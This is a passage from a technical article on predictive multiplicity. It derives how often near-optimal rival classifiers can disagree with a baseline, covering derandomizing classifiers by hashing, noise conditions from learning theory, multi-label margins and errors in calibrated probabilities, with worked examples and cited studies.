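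The coin matters most when many people have identical records. Suppose everyone within each of the five groups has the same record. A deterministic rival must then flip a whole group or none of it. Flipping the 70%, 90% or 98% group would add far more than the 20 errors allowed, and flipping the 52% and 60% groups together would add 24. The rival can flip either of those last two groups but not both, so it can disagree on at most 10% of people. With a coin, it can disagree on 18%. Such large groups of identical records are most likely when a dataset has only a few features, each with a few possible values.

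If the 100 people in the 60% group all have different records, the tie doesn't matter. A deterministic rival can flip the predictions for any 80 of them and keep the baseline's predictions for the other 20. It then disagrees with the baseline on exactly 180 people and adds 20 errors, the same as the randomised rival does on average.

The budget will not always run out at a whole flip, but with N separate records the randomised and deterministic rivals differ by less than one flip on average. The deterministic rival flips records in order of margin, smallest first, until the next flip would exceed the budget. If it makes k flips, the randomised rival can make k plus a fraction on average. At a tolerance of 1.99%, for example, the randomised rival flips 179.5 people on average and the deterministic one flips 179. No deterministic rival can flip more, because even the 180 smallest margins add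 up to more than the budget. The disagreement rates therefore differ by less than 1/N, or 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 people. Dai and colleagues use a similar argument to show that when their method reduces disparities in error rates, leaving out the last, fractional person worsens the result by at most an amount proportional to 1/N.

When several people share a record, the same procedure applies to whole groups of identical records. The rival then loses less than the share of people in the one group that it cannot flip completely while staying near-optimal. In the five-group example with identical records, that group makes up 10% of the population and the loss is 8 percentage points.

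### Replacing the coin with a fixed rule

A classifier that actually randomises its decisions is awkward to use. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, object that it may treat the same person differently on different occasions, and that people can exploit this by trying again. Suppose a bank's baseline classifier would approve applicants in the 60% group, but the randomised classifier rejects them 80% of the time. Under the randomised classifier, someone in this group who applies five times has a 67% chance of being approved at least once.

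A developer can avoid this with a hash function, which turns each record into a number that looks random but is always the same for that record. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rival can flip the prediction for a member of the 60% group whenever the number is below 0.8. This flips about 80% of the group's predictions, and anyone who reapplies with the same record gets the same answer.

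The idea comes from *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019). Training under constraints, including limits on churn, often produces randomised classifiers, and Cotter and colleagues wanted fixed replacements for them. In the version Wu and colleagues describe, the developer sorts the records into buckets, and a hash function with k possible values gives each bucket a threshold. The fixed classifier answers 1 if the randomised classifier's probability of answering 1 is at or above that threshold. Averaged over the choice of hash function, the share of cases that receive the answer 1 differs from the randomised classifier's by at most 1/k. This share varies little from one hash function to another if k is large and no bucket holds a large share of the cases.

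A particular hash function usually won't flip exactly 80 of the 100 people in the 60% group. If their records all differ and the function's outputs for any two of them are independent, the number of flips has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 4. The expected number of errors added by these flips has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Nearly half of such functions would therefore push the rival slightly over its tolerance. A developer who needs to stay within it can set the flip probability slightly below 0.8, try another function or choose the 80 people directly.

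The overshoot shrinks as the population grows. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, bound the change in a classifier's error rate when a separate coin toss permanently fixes the answer for each record. The bound is small if no record combines a large margin with a large share of the population. For a million people in the same five proportions, all with different records, the chance of missing the intended accuracy by more than 0.01 percentage points is below 1.4% by their inequality. The developer doesn't have to store a million coin tosses, because Larsen and colleagues replace them with a hash function that takes little memory and whose outputs are independent on any small set of records.

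Hashing cannot separate people with identical records, because their records all hash to the same number. A developer could add something unrelated to the outcome, such as an application number, and hash that too. This leaves every η unchanged but lets the rival classify people in the group differently. An applicant could then get a different answer by reapplying under a new application number, so a permanent customer number would work better.

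Hashing can also treat similar people differently. Under the 0.8 rule, any two members of the 60% group with different records have a 32% chance that one is flipped and the other is not, however alike they are. Wu and colleagues prove that in the worst case the method is almost as inconsistent as answering everyone at random. They consider instead using a single random threshold for everyone, which preserves the original classifier's similar treatment of similar people as well as any method can.

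But a single threshold works badly here. If the baseline gives the whole 60% group the same label, one draw of the threshold flips the labels of either all 100 people or none of them. The average is still 80 flips, but four draws out of five produce a classifier that adds 24 errors and so falls outside the Rashomon set. Wu and colleagues offer a compromise that uses hash functions designed to give similar records the same value. It usually treats similar people alike, and it varies less overall than a single threshold.

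Larsen and colleagues show that replacing a randomised classifier with a deterministic one can be much harder if the classifier must perform well on several populations at once. If the same record has different label probabilities in different populations, finding a good deterministic classifier can be computationally intractable, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. If every record has the same η in all populations, an efficient method gives records the more likely label where the training data make that label clear, and labels the rest by fixed coin tosses. The maximum disagreement D(ε) involves only one population, so this difficulty does not arise.

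## The lowest bound obtainable from the cumulative distribution

A developer can calculate the maximum disagreement D(ε) from F, the cumulative distribution of margins, without building the rival classifier that reaches it. Each cut-off t gives an upper limit on disagreement, and the lowest of these limits equals D(ε).

### A bound from one value of F

Choose any t above 0 and sort a rival's flips by margin. The flips with margins of at most t cannot outnumber the cases with such margins, so they make up at most F(t) of the population. Every other flip costs more than t in expected accuracy. The tolerance allows a total cost of ε, so these flips make up at most ε/t of the population. Together,

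$$\Pr(h\ne h_0)\ \le\ F(t)+\frac{\varepsilon}{t}.$$

Suppose 8% of a lender's applicants have margins of at most 0.1. At a tolerance of 1%, a rival can disagree with the baseline on at most 8% + 10% = 18% of all applicants.

Raising t increases F(t) but reduces ε/t, so a developer who knows all of F should try several values of t and use the lowest bound. A developer who knows only that F(0.1) is 8% cannot get a bound below 18%. The 8% might all have a margin of zero, and everyone else might have a margin barely above 0.1. A rival classifier could then reverse the decisions for the 8% without losing expected accuracy, use its whole tolerance to reverse decisions for the others, and disagree on almost 18%.

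### Counting the cost of the cheapest flips

The simple bound assumes that flipping a prediction with a margin of at most t does not reduce accuracy, which is usually wrong. If the margins of the lender's 8% are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, flipping them all lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, two fifths of the tolerance.

To include this cost, let φ be the probability that the rival flips a case. Because φ lies between 0 and 1, φ(t − M) is never larger than t − M when the margin is below t, and never larger than zero when it is above. Averaging over the population gives

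$$t\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}[M\varphi]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\max(t-M,0)]=\int_0^t F(s)\,ds.$$

The last step holds because a case with margin M counts towards F(s) for every s from M upwards. Between 0 and t, that is a stretch of length t − M, or nothing if M exceeds t. Since E[Mφ] is at most ε,

$$\Pr(h\ne h_0)\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon+\int_0^t F(s)\,ds}{t}.$$

For the lender, the area under F up to 0.1 is 0.004, so the bound falls from 18% to (0.010 + 0.004)/0.1 = 14%. The sharper bound is never above the simple one at the same t, because F(s) is at most F(t) for every s up to t, which makes the area at most tF(t).

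Setting t to 1, the highest useful cut-off, reduces the sharper bound to the bound from error rates. The area under F from 0 to 1 is the average of 1 − M. The baseline's chance of error on a case is (1 − M)/2, so this average is 2R and the formula becomes 2R + ε. This bound is exact only if the rival that disagrees most flips every case with a margin below 1. In most populations, a small tolerance is used up long before the rival has flipped all those cases, and a smaller t gives a lower bound.

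### Why no lower bound is valid

Finding the maximum disagreement is a linear programme, a problem in which the quantity to maximise and the limits on it are all linear in the unknowns. Every linear programme has a dual, which looks for prices to put on the limits. Here λ (lambda) is the price of a unit of lost accuracy, and u(x) is the price of permission to flip case x. Neither can be negative, and together they must cover the value of every flip, which is 1:

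$$\lambda M(x)+u(x)\ \ge\ 1\quad\text{for every } x.$$

Any prices that do this give an upper limit on disagreement, because

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[(\lambda M+u)\varphi]\ \le\ \lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}[u].$$

The limit is lowest when u is as small as the condition permits, which is 1 − λM where that is positive and zero elsewhere. Substituting λ = 1/t then gives the sharper bound. The dual therefore minimizes over exactly the bounds given by different values of t, plus the trivial limit of 100% at λ = 0.

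The flipping rule φ*, which takes the smallest margins first, shows that the lowest of these limits is exact. Let t be its cut-off. The rule flips every case below t and none above it, so φ*(t − M) equals max(t − M, 0) for every case. It also uses the whole tolerance. Both inequalities in the derivation of the sharper bound then become equalities, and

$$D(\varepsilon)=\inf_{t>0}\ \frac{\varepsilon+\int_0^t F(s)\,ds}{t}\qquad\text{for } 0\le\varepsilon\le\mathbb{E}[M].$$

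The formula has an infimum instead of a minimum because, at zero tolerance, the bound may approach its lowest value as t shrinks towards 0 without reaching it. For any larger ε, D(ε) is 100%.

No smaller bound is valid, because φ* stays within the tolerance and disagrees with the baseline exactly as often as this bound allows. A developer can lower the bound only by ruling out some rival classifiers, for example by forbidding randomized predictions where many people share a record, or by restricting the model class.

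The closest published statement of the formula appears to be a step in a proof by Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Beyond Tsybakov*. For any classifier and any u above 0, they show that

$$\text{lost accuracy}\ \ge\ u\,\Pr(\mu>0)-\int_0^u \Pr(0<\mu\le t)\,dt,$$

where μ (mu) is the margin on cases the classifier flips and zero on the rest. Since Pr(0 < μ ≤ t) is at most F(t), rearranging gives the sharper bound for flips with positive margins. Mohri and Zhong wanted to limit a classifier's lost accuracy in terms of how far its average cross-entropy, or a similar loss, is above the minimum, so they go on to substitute an assumed shape for the distribution. They do not show that any rival reaches the bound.

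### Reading the bound off a sorted list

For a list of N cases, the calculation needs no integral. Sort the margins from smallest to largest and keep a running total. After k cases, the total $S_k$ is the number of expected errors that flipping those k predictions would add. Stop when the next margin, $M_{(k+1)}$, would take the total above Nε, and divide what is left of the tolerance by that margin:

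$$D(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\left(k+\frac{N\varepsilon-S_k}{M_{(k+1)}}\right).$$

The margins should come from a model trained without the labels of the cases it scores. Dai and colleagues did this for three datasets, the largest with 184,308 health records. They split each dataset into five parts and estimated the probabilities in each part with a model trained on the other four.

For the five-group population, the running totals are as follows.

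| Group | Margin | Share of people so far, F | Accuracy lost by flipping them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 40% | 10.4% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 70% | 34.4% |
| 98% | 0.96 | 100% | 63.2% |

A tolerance of 2% is used up within the 60% group, at the same 18% disagreement as before. The formula gives the same result. F is zero up to 0.04 and 10% from there to 0.20, so the area under it up to t = 0.20 is 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016, and the bound is (0.020 + 0.016)/0.20 = 18%. Other cut-offs give higher bounds, such as 26% at t = 0.10, 19% at t = 0.40 and 38.8% at t = 1, which is the bound from error rates alone.

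The simple bound falls to about 20% just below t = 0.20, where F is still 10% and ε/t is almost exactly 10%. At t = 0.20, the bound jumps to 30% because F then includes the whole 60% group. A developer who uses the simple bound on data with large ties should therefore try values of t just below each tie.

The simple bound is never far off, provided the developer searches for the best t. Let S be its lowest value. Then F(t) is at least S − ε/t for every t, so the cheapest share q of the population has margins no larger than ε/(S − q). Flipping the cheapest share p therefore costs at most

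$$\int_0^p\frac{\varepsilon}{S-q}\,dq=\varepsilon\ln\frac{S}{S-p},$$

which is equal to ε when p is (1 − 1/e)S, or about 63% of S. So if the simple bound is 20%, the true maximum must be at least 12.6%, whatever the rest of F looks like.

### Margins spread evenly from 0 to 1

In a population whose margins are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 10% of cases have margins of at most 0.1, 50% have margins of at most 0.5, and in general F(t) = t. The area under F up to t is t²/2, so the sharper bound is

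$$\frac{\varepsilon}{t}+\frac{t}{2}.$$

This is lowest at t = √(2ε), where both terms are equal, and there

$$D(\varepsilon)=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

A tolerance of 1% therefore allows disagreement of up to 14.1%. As a check, the rival that reaches this limit flips every case with a margin below 0.141. Those cases have an average margin of about 0.071, and 14.1% of 0.071 is 1%.

The simple bound, t + ε/t, is lowest at t = √ε, where it equals 2√ε, or 20% for ε = 1%. The average margin is 0.5, so the baseline is 75% accurate, and the bound from error rates alone is 2 × 25% + 1% = 51%.

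| Tolerance | Maximum disagreement | Simple bound | Error rates alone | Flips per added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 50.01% | 141 |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 6.3% | 50.1% | 45 |
| 1% | 14.1% | 20.0% | 51% | 14 |
| 5% | 31.6% | 44.7% | 55% | 6 |

As the tolerance shrinks, the bound from error rates hardly changes, whereas the true maximum falls slowly towards zero. A developer has to cut the tolerance to a quarter to halve the maximum disagreement, and even at a tolerance of one case in 10,000, a rival classifier can still change the answers for 141 cases in 10,000.

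### Why small tolerances allow so much

For a fixed t, the sharper bound is a straight line in ε with slope 1/t. At each ε, D takes the lowest value on any of these lines, so it is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening. Its slope at any tolerance is 1/t, where t is the cut-off for that tolerance. This slope is the number of extra flips that one more expected error allows. In the evenly spread population, a rival already using a tolerance of 1% can add only about seven flips for one more expected error, half its average per expected error so far.

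For the five groups, D consists of five straight segments whose slopes fall from 25 to about 1.04. The first 0.4 percentage points of tolerance allow a disagreement of 10%. The last 10% of disagreement, all within the 98% group, requires another 9.6 points of tolerance.

At zero tolerance, D equals F(0), the share of exact ties. If there are no ties but margins come arbitrarily close to zero, D starts at zero with an infinite slope, so a very small tolerance allows a disagreement many times its size, as in the evenly spread population. The ratio of disagreement to tolerance is bounded only if every margin is above some fixed positive number.

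### Noise conditions in learning theory

Learning theorists have studied the share of cases near 50% since the 1990s, mainly to explain how quickly algorithms approach the Bayes-optimal accuracy as they get more data. Mammen and Tsybakov (1999), in *Smooth Discrimination Analysis*, considered the problem of deciding which of two populations an observation comes from. They assumed that the region where the two populations' probability densities differ by at most s has a size of at most a constant times $s^\alpha$, for small s. In terms of margins, the assumption is

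$$F(t)\ \le\ C\,t^{\alpha}.$$

A large α means that few cases have margins near zero. Substituting this into the sharper bound and choosing the best t gives

$$D(\varepsilon)\ \le\ C^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha}}\left(\frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha}\,\varepsilon\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}}.$$

Disagreement is therefore at most of order $\varepsilon^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. The table compares three populations where F(t) is exactly $t^\alpha$, so the formula gives the true maximum.

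| F(t) | α | Cases with margins of at most 0.1 | D at a tolerance of 1% | D at a tolerance of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √t | 1/2 | 31.6% | 31.1% | 6.7% |
| t | 1 | 10% | 14.1% | 1.4% |
| t² | 2 | 1% | 6.1% | 0.3% |

Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 reduces the maximum disagreement by a factor of about 5 in the noisiest of these populations, 10 in the evenly spread one, and about 22 in the least noisy.

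Other populations share the evenly spread population's α of 1. Mammen and Tsybakov point out that, under some regularity conditions, α is 1 if the difference between the two densities passes through zero with a non-zero slope. If the first r derivatives of the difference are also zero at the boundary, α falls to 1/(r + 1). Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, calls α = 1 a typical intermediate case, between a sudden jump in η at the boundary and a plateau around 0.5. For example, if η passes steadily through 0.5 as an applicant's income rises, and incomes are spread smoothly around that point, D grows roughly with the square root of the tolerance.

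Tsybakov also proves a disagreement bound, using the same method as the simple bound in different notation. He removes from the disagreement region all cases with η within t of 0.5. Each remaining flip raises that case's probability of error by at least 2t, and he chooses the t that gives the best bound. For evenly spread margins, his constants give 2√ε, which is 20% at a tolerance of 1%, while Mohri and Zhong's give √(2ε), the exact maximum. The two methods always give the same exponent of ε.

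The converse also holds, as Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) note for two labels in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*. Suppose disagreement never exceeds $c\,\varepsilon^{\beta}$, with β between 0 and 1. A rival that flips the baseline's prediction on every case with a margin of at most t disagrees with it on a fraction F(t) of cases and loses at most tF(t) of accuracy, so F(t) ≤ c(tF(t))^β. Solving for F(t) bounds it by a power law with exponent α = β/(1 − β), so a limit on how fast disagreement can grow with the tolerance also limits how many cases can have margins near zero.

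#### No margins below a minimum

A stricter condition rules out small margins altogether. Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016), in *Localization of VC Classes*, state it for labels of +1 and −1, where it requires every margin to be at least a fixed number, and credit it to Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*. It is usually called Massart noise. If no margin is below m, the area under F up to m is zero, and the sharper bound at t = m is

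$$D(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{m}.$$

Disagreement is now at most a fixed multiple of the tolerance, such as 2.5 times when m is 0.4.

The bound is weak when only a few cases have the smallest margin. In the five-group population, m is 0.04, so at a tolerance of 2% the bound is 50%, which is higher than the 38.8% from error rates. The bound assumes that every flipped prediction adds only 0.04 expected errors, but only 10% of people have margins that small. It is exact for tolerances up to 0.4%, because the rival can then use the whole tolerance on flips within the 52% group.

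#### Why disagreement affects the speed of learning

These conditions help learning algorithms because they limit how much near-optimal classifiers can disagree. Cases on which two classifiers agree add nothing to the measured difference in their accuracy, so the standard error of that difference on n labelled cases is at most √(d/n), where d is the disagreement rate. With 10,000 labels, this bound is about 0.37 percentage points for classifiers that disagree on 14% of cases and 0.1 points for classifiers that disagree on 1%.

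Without any noise condition, the guaranteed gap to the best accuracy shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. Under conditions like Mammen and Tsybakov's, it shrinks faster for some classifiers. *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) starts from this result.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, established the best possible guarantee for general model classes. Earlier upper and lower limits had differed by a logarithmic factor for about twenty years. Write β for α/(1 + α), the exponent in the disagreement bound, and d for the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model class is. If the class contains the Bayes-optimal classifier, their algorithm loses at most an amount of order

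$$\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{\frac{1}{2-\beta}}$$

relative to it, with high probability and enough data. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate. Theirs divides the cases into regions with roughly similar noise levels and looks for a classifier in the class that satisfies a separate error limit in each region.

Combining this guarantee with the disagreement bound gives a limit on disagreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier that shrinks more slowly than the limit on lost accuracy. When α is 1, β is 1/2, and a thousand times more data reduces the limit on lost accuracy by a factor of 100 but the limit on disagreement by a factor of only 10.

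#### Rivals that leave the closest cases alone

Noise conditions based on F can be too pessimistic for a restricted model class, because they count every case near 50%, even if no model in the class would flip it. Mohri and Zhong's condition counts only the cases that a given classifier flips. To prove that this requirement is weaker, they use the extreme example of a class containing only the Bayes-optimal classifier, where no case can flip however many margins are near zero.

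In a less extreme case, suppose every model in a lender's class gives the 52% group the same answers as the baseline. The smallest margin that any rival can flip is then 0.20, and at a tolerance of 2% the maximum disagreement falls from 18% to 10%. To use this lower limit, though, the lender has to know which cases its models can flip, and it cannot learn that from the predicted probabilities.

### More than two labels

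With more than two possible labels, a rival that disagrees with the baseline loses the least expected accuracy by choosing the second most likely label. The margin becomes the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, and F is the cumulative distribution of that gap. Switching to any less likely label loses at least as much accuracy and adds no more disagreement, so the formula for D(ε) and its proof stay the same.

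In this example, a model assigns one of three diagnoses to each of 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Probabilities of the three diagnoses | Margin | Cost of switching everyone to the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 300 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30 | 90 |
| 500 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.84 | 420 |

At a tolerance of 2%, a rival can add 20 expected errors. Switching all 200 of the least certain patients to their second most likely diagnosis adds 10, and switching about 33 of the next group adds the other 10, for a disagreement of 23.3%. If the rival gave the least certain patients their third most likely diagnosis instead, each switch would add 0.15 expected errors, and it could switch only 133 patients.

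A developer needs the two highest probabilities for each case, because the highest alone no longer determines the margin. Applying the two-label formula |2p − 1| to the likeliest diagnosis would give a margin of 0.2 for both the 0.40 and 0.60 groups. This is four times the true margin for the 0.40 group and two thirds of the true margin for the 0.60 group.

With more than two labels, the formula now improves on the bound from error rates even at t = 1. It gives the baseline's error rate plus the average probability of the runner-up plus ε. With two labels, the runner-up accounts for all of the baseline's chance of error, so the sum is 2R + ε. With more labels, the others account for some of that chance, so the sum is smaller. For the 1,000 patients, it is 29% + 19% + 2% = 50%, compared with 60% from error rates.

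Mao and colleagues define the margin the same way and prove that the power-law bound on disagreement holds for any number of labels. They say nobody had formally analysed these properties of the noise condition for more than two labels, although the two-label result was well known.

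## What the predicted probabilities must represent, and how errors in them change the bound

The formula for D(ε) uses true conditional probabilities, but developers have only a model's predicted probabilities. If the predictions are exact, the calculated limit holds for every rival classifier. If they are calibrated but leave out information, it holds only for rivals that leave out the same information. If they are wrong by a known average amount, developers can allow for the error by using a larger tolerance in the formula.

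### Exact probabilities

The bound D(ε) holds for every rival if each predicted probability equals η given every feature a rival may use, including those the baseline ignores. Suppose a lender has exact probabilities based on income and debts, but a rival model also uses bank statements. The statements might split applicants with a probability of 0.6 evenly into a group at 0.9 and a group at 0.3. The rival gains accuracy by flipping the predictions for the second group, although the lender's margins imply that each flip adds 0.2 expected errors. Before calculating the bound, the lender must therefore decide what data a rival could use. Information unrelated to the outcome, such as a coin toss, makes no difference.

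### Calibrated scores that leave out information

If a rival classifier's only input is a calibrated score, that score equals the true conditional probability given the input. The bound D(ε) calculated from the scores therefore holds for all such rivals, including randomised ones. Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017), in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, prove that applying the usual threshold to a calibrated score is the best way to make decisions from the score alone.

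A rival that uses the underlying features can disagree more than the bound D allows, as a toy example from Marx and colleagues shows. Classifier A predicts label 1 for 75 cases, correctly for 50 of them, and correctly predicts label 0 for the other 25. A model that scores the 75 cases at 2/3 and the 25 at 0 is calibrated and makes the same predictions as A. Its margins are 1/3 and 1, so D(0) = 0. Yet a second classifier, B, is as accurate as A and disagrees with it on 50 of the 100 cases.

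B flips A's predictions on 50 of the cases scored at 2/3. According to the scores, this should reduce the number of correct predictions by about 17. The number actually stays the same, because A is wrong on half of those 50 cases, not a third. B can pick out these cases because it uses the two features separately.

In the five-group population, information that the scores ignore can raise the limit from 18% to 38.8%. Of every 100 people in the 60% group, 60 might be certain to have the label the baseline predicts and 40 certain to have the other, with similar splits in the other groups. The scores would still be calibrated, but a rival that can tell these people apart could correct all the baseline's errors. The limit therefore returns to 2R + ε, and calibration alone cannot lower it.

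The limit can rise this far even when the baseline is Bayes-optimal. The 60% group might instead contain 80 exact coin tosses and 20 people whose label is certain. If the other groups split in the same way, the population is the earlier one, with 368 coin tosses and 632 certain cases, where a rival can also disagree on 38.8%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy can still have scores that differ from η everywhere.

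Ignoring information never makes the calculated D(ε) too high, because the rival classifiers still include those that use only the score. For the five groups, the true maximum disagreement with the baseline is therefore between 18% and 38.8%.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, calculate how much accuracy the ignored information could add. Let V be the variance of η among cases with the same calibrated score s. For a score of at least 0.5, using all the features raises accuracy on those cases by at least

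$$2\max\{V-(1-s)(s-\tfrac12),\,0\}$$

and at most

$$\sqrt{V+(s-\tfrac12)^2}-(s-\tfrac12).$$

In the earlier cancer example, half the patients scored at 0.6 have a true probability of 1 and the other half have 0.2, so V is 0.16. The formulas give a gain between 24 and 31 percentage points, and the actual gain is 30.

The same variance matters more near the threshold. If V is 0.04, the accuracy gain is between 8 and 20 percentage points at a score of 0.5, but between zero and 4.7 points at a score of 0.9. Any accuracy a rival classifier gains this way can offset the accuracy lost by flipping more predictions elsewhere.

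### Probabilities with a known average error

Suppose a developer knows that the predicted probabilities p differ from η by at most κ (kappa) on average, so that E|p − η| ≤ κ. Let the baseline predict label 1 when p is above 0.5, and let $\hat M=|2p-1|$ be the predicted margin. Write m for the accuracy actually lost, in expectation, by flipping the baseline's prediction. This is negative where the baseline predicts the less likely label. An error in p changes the margin by twice as much, so $|\hat M-m|=2|p-\eta|$. For a rival that flips cases with probability φ,

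$$\mathbb{E}[\hat M\varphi]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[m\varphi]+2\,\mathbb{E}|p-\eta|\ \le\ \varepsilon+2\kappa.$$

Any rival within the tolerance ε therefore appears, judged by the predicted margins, to lose at most ε + 2κ. If $\hat D$ is the maximum disagreement calculated from the predicted margins, then

$$\Pr(h\ne h_0)\ \le\ \hat D(\varepsilon+2\kappa).$$

This holds for rivals that use any of the features, and the baseline does not have to be Bayes-optimal.

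With κ = 0.01, a tolerance of 2% becomes 4%, or 40 expected errors among the 1,000 people in the five groups. Flipping the predictions for everyone in the 52% and 60% groups uses 24 of these. The remaining 16 allow 40 flips in the 70% group, so the limit rises from 18% to 24%.

The correction is sometimes exact. Suppose the people in the 60% group actually have a probability of 55%, and all the other predictions are right. The average error over the population is then 0.005. Flipping the whole group adds only 10 expected errors, which leaves 6 of the allowed 20 for the 70% group and brings the total to 215 flips, or 21.5% of the population. The corrected formula, which uses a tolerance of 3%, gives the same percentage.

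The model in this example is overconfident, so its margins look too large and the uncorrected limit is too low. Underconfidence has the opposite effect. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident and boosted trees underconfident, so an uncorrected limit is riskier with a neural network.

The developer can often use a smaller correction. A rival benefits only from cases whose margins the model overstates. If overstated and understated margins balance out, at most half of the total error can help it. In general, the tolerance only has to rise to

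$$\varepsilon+\kappa+g,$$

where g is the baseline's accuracy according to the predicted probabilities minus its actual accuracy. A developer can estimate g from labelled cases, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point for 10,000 of them. For calibrated scores g is zero, and with κ = 0.01 the five-group limit is 21.5% instead of 24%.

The table uses the general correction of 2κ, at a tolerance of 2%.

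| Average error κ | Limit for the five groups | Limit for evenly spread margins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 19% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 24% | 28% |
| 0.02 | 29% | 35% |

Small errors matter most when the tolerance is also small. With evenly spread margins and κ = 0.01, the limit is 20% even at zero tolerance, so a developer cannot guarantee less disagreement by requiring equal accuracy. When errors are large, the corrected limit is no better than 2R + ε. For the five groups, this happens once κ reaches about 0.08, even if g is zero.

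### What labelled data can establish

A developer can test calibration by taking the cases with scores in some range, such as 0.55 to 0.65, and comparing their average score with the share that have label 1. Gao and colleagues weight this difference by the share of all cases that fall in the range, and take the largest result over all ranges. They show that, for one fixed model and n validation cases, the measured value differs from the true value by at most an amount of order √(log n/n).

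The usual measure, expected calibration error, is harder to estimate. It averages the gap between each score and the share of cases with exactly that score whose label is 1. When scores are continuous, almost no two cases have the same score, so developers group scores into bins, and the estimate depends on the bins they choose. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) shows that this measure cannot, in general, be reliably estimated for continuous scores. The paper proposes Cutoff Calibration Error, which is essentially the measure that Gao and colleagues used. A small value means that moving the threshold on the score would not improve decisions much, but using other features still might.

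Estimating κ is harder still, because it depends on the true probability for each record and most records appear only once. Suppose that in one population each applicant's outcome is a coin toss weighted by the model's score. In a second population, someone tossed the coin for every possible record in advance, so each record's outcome is fixed. A validation sample with no repeated records looks the same in both. The scores equal the true probabilities in the first population, but in the second every true probability is 0 or 1, and κ would be about 0.25 with the five groups' scores.

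Gao and colleagues prove a theorem about this difficulty that applies when no record makes up more than 1/(10n²) of the population, where n is the number of validation cases. For 1,000 cases, that limit is one in 10 million. Under this condition, no test can reliably accept exact probabilities and also reject every set of probabilities whose average error is more than half the baseline's predicted error rate. For the five groups, half the predicted error rate is 9.2 percentage points. The correction stops helping at about 8 points, so a test that cannot rule out an error of 9.2 points cannot support a useful correction.

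A useful value of κ must therefore come from an assumption, such as that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, or from data in which records repeat. If everyone in each of the five groups had the same record, a developer could count how often each label occurs in each group. Barber (2020) reaches a related conclusion in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, calculating a minimum length for any confidence interval for η that is valid without assumptions about the data.

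Labelled data can show that a model has ignored information. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2022) take cases with similar scores and use half of them to build a decision tree that divides them into regions. They then use the other half to compare how often each label occurs in each region. A difference beyond sampling error means that the score misses variation in η. Finding no such difference doesn't show that the model has used all the information, because η may still vary within the regions.

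They applied this test to 15 image classifiers. Most showed substantial hidden variation on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other unusual renditions, but little or none on ordinary photographs like those they were trained on. A language model showed it on unfamiliar topics but not familiar ones. Recalibration did not remove the variation, because it can change the score that a group of cases shares but cannot give those cases different scores.

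The estimate also helps predict whether further training will improve decisions. In the 2025 experiments, with six pretrained models and 14 hate-speech datasets, it explained about half the variation in the gains from further training over recalibration alone. Calibration errors and standard performance measures explained at most a tenth. The gains also tended to be larger than the estimate, as expected if the estimate captures only part of the hidden variation.

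Comparing a model with a second one can also reveal information that the first does not use. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) shows that if two models' probabilities differ substantially on enough cases, a developer can use the disagreement to improve the models. Each correction lowers one model's average squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end. The paper proves that the two models then give similar probabilities for almost all cases. Their predicted classes can still differ, because probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 are similar but fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

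### Estimates on real datasets

Dai and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated probabilities for their three benchmark datasets: German Credit, Adult and Heritage Health. Their cross-validated logistic regressions matched the highest accuracies typically reported for these datasets. They repeated the experiments with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and can capture interactions that logistic regression misses. They found "no notable differences".

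This makes it less likely that their conclusions depend on the form of the model. But it does not give an upper limit on κ. Both methods could miss the same information, and they could give similar results for a whole dataset while assigning different probabilities to the same person. Comparing the two sets of probabilities case by case would give a lower limit. If they differ by 4 percentage points on average, at least one has an average error of 2 points or more.

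### Recalibration and disagreement between models

Developers often recalibrate a model's scores before using them. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) tested how this affects disagreement between competing models on nine credit datasets of 1,000 to 251,503 cases. Cavus used 60% of each dataset to train up to 20 models (including boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regressions), 20% to fit the recalibration, and the rest to test the results.

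The competing models were those with an AUC within 5% of the best model's. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random case with label 1 above a random case with label 0. Cavus recalibrated each model by three methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, beta calibration fits a more flexible curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps. The table shows the average share of competing models that disagreed with the best one about a case.

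| Recalibration | Cases in the majority class | Cases in the minority class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 13.8% |
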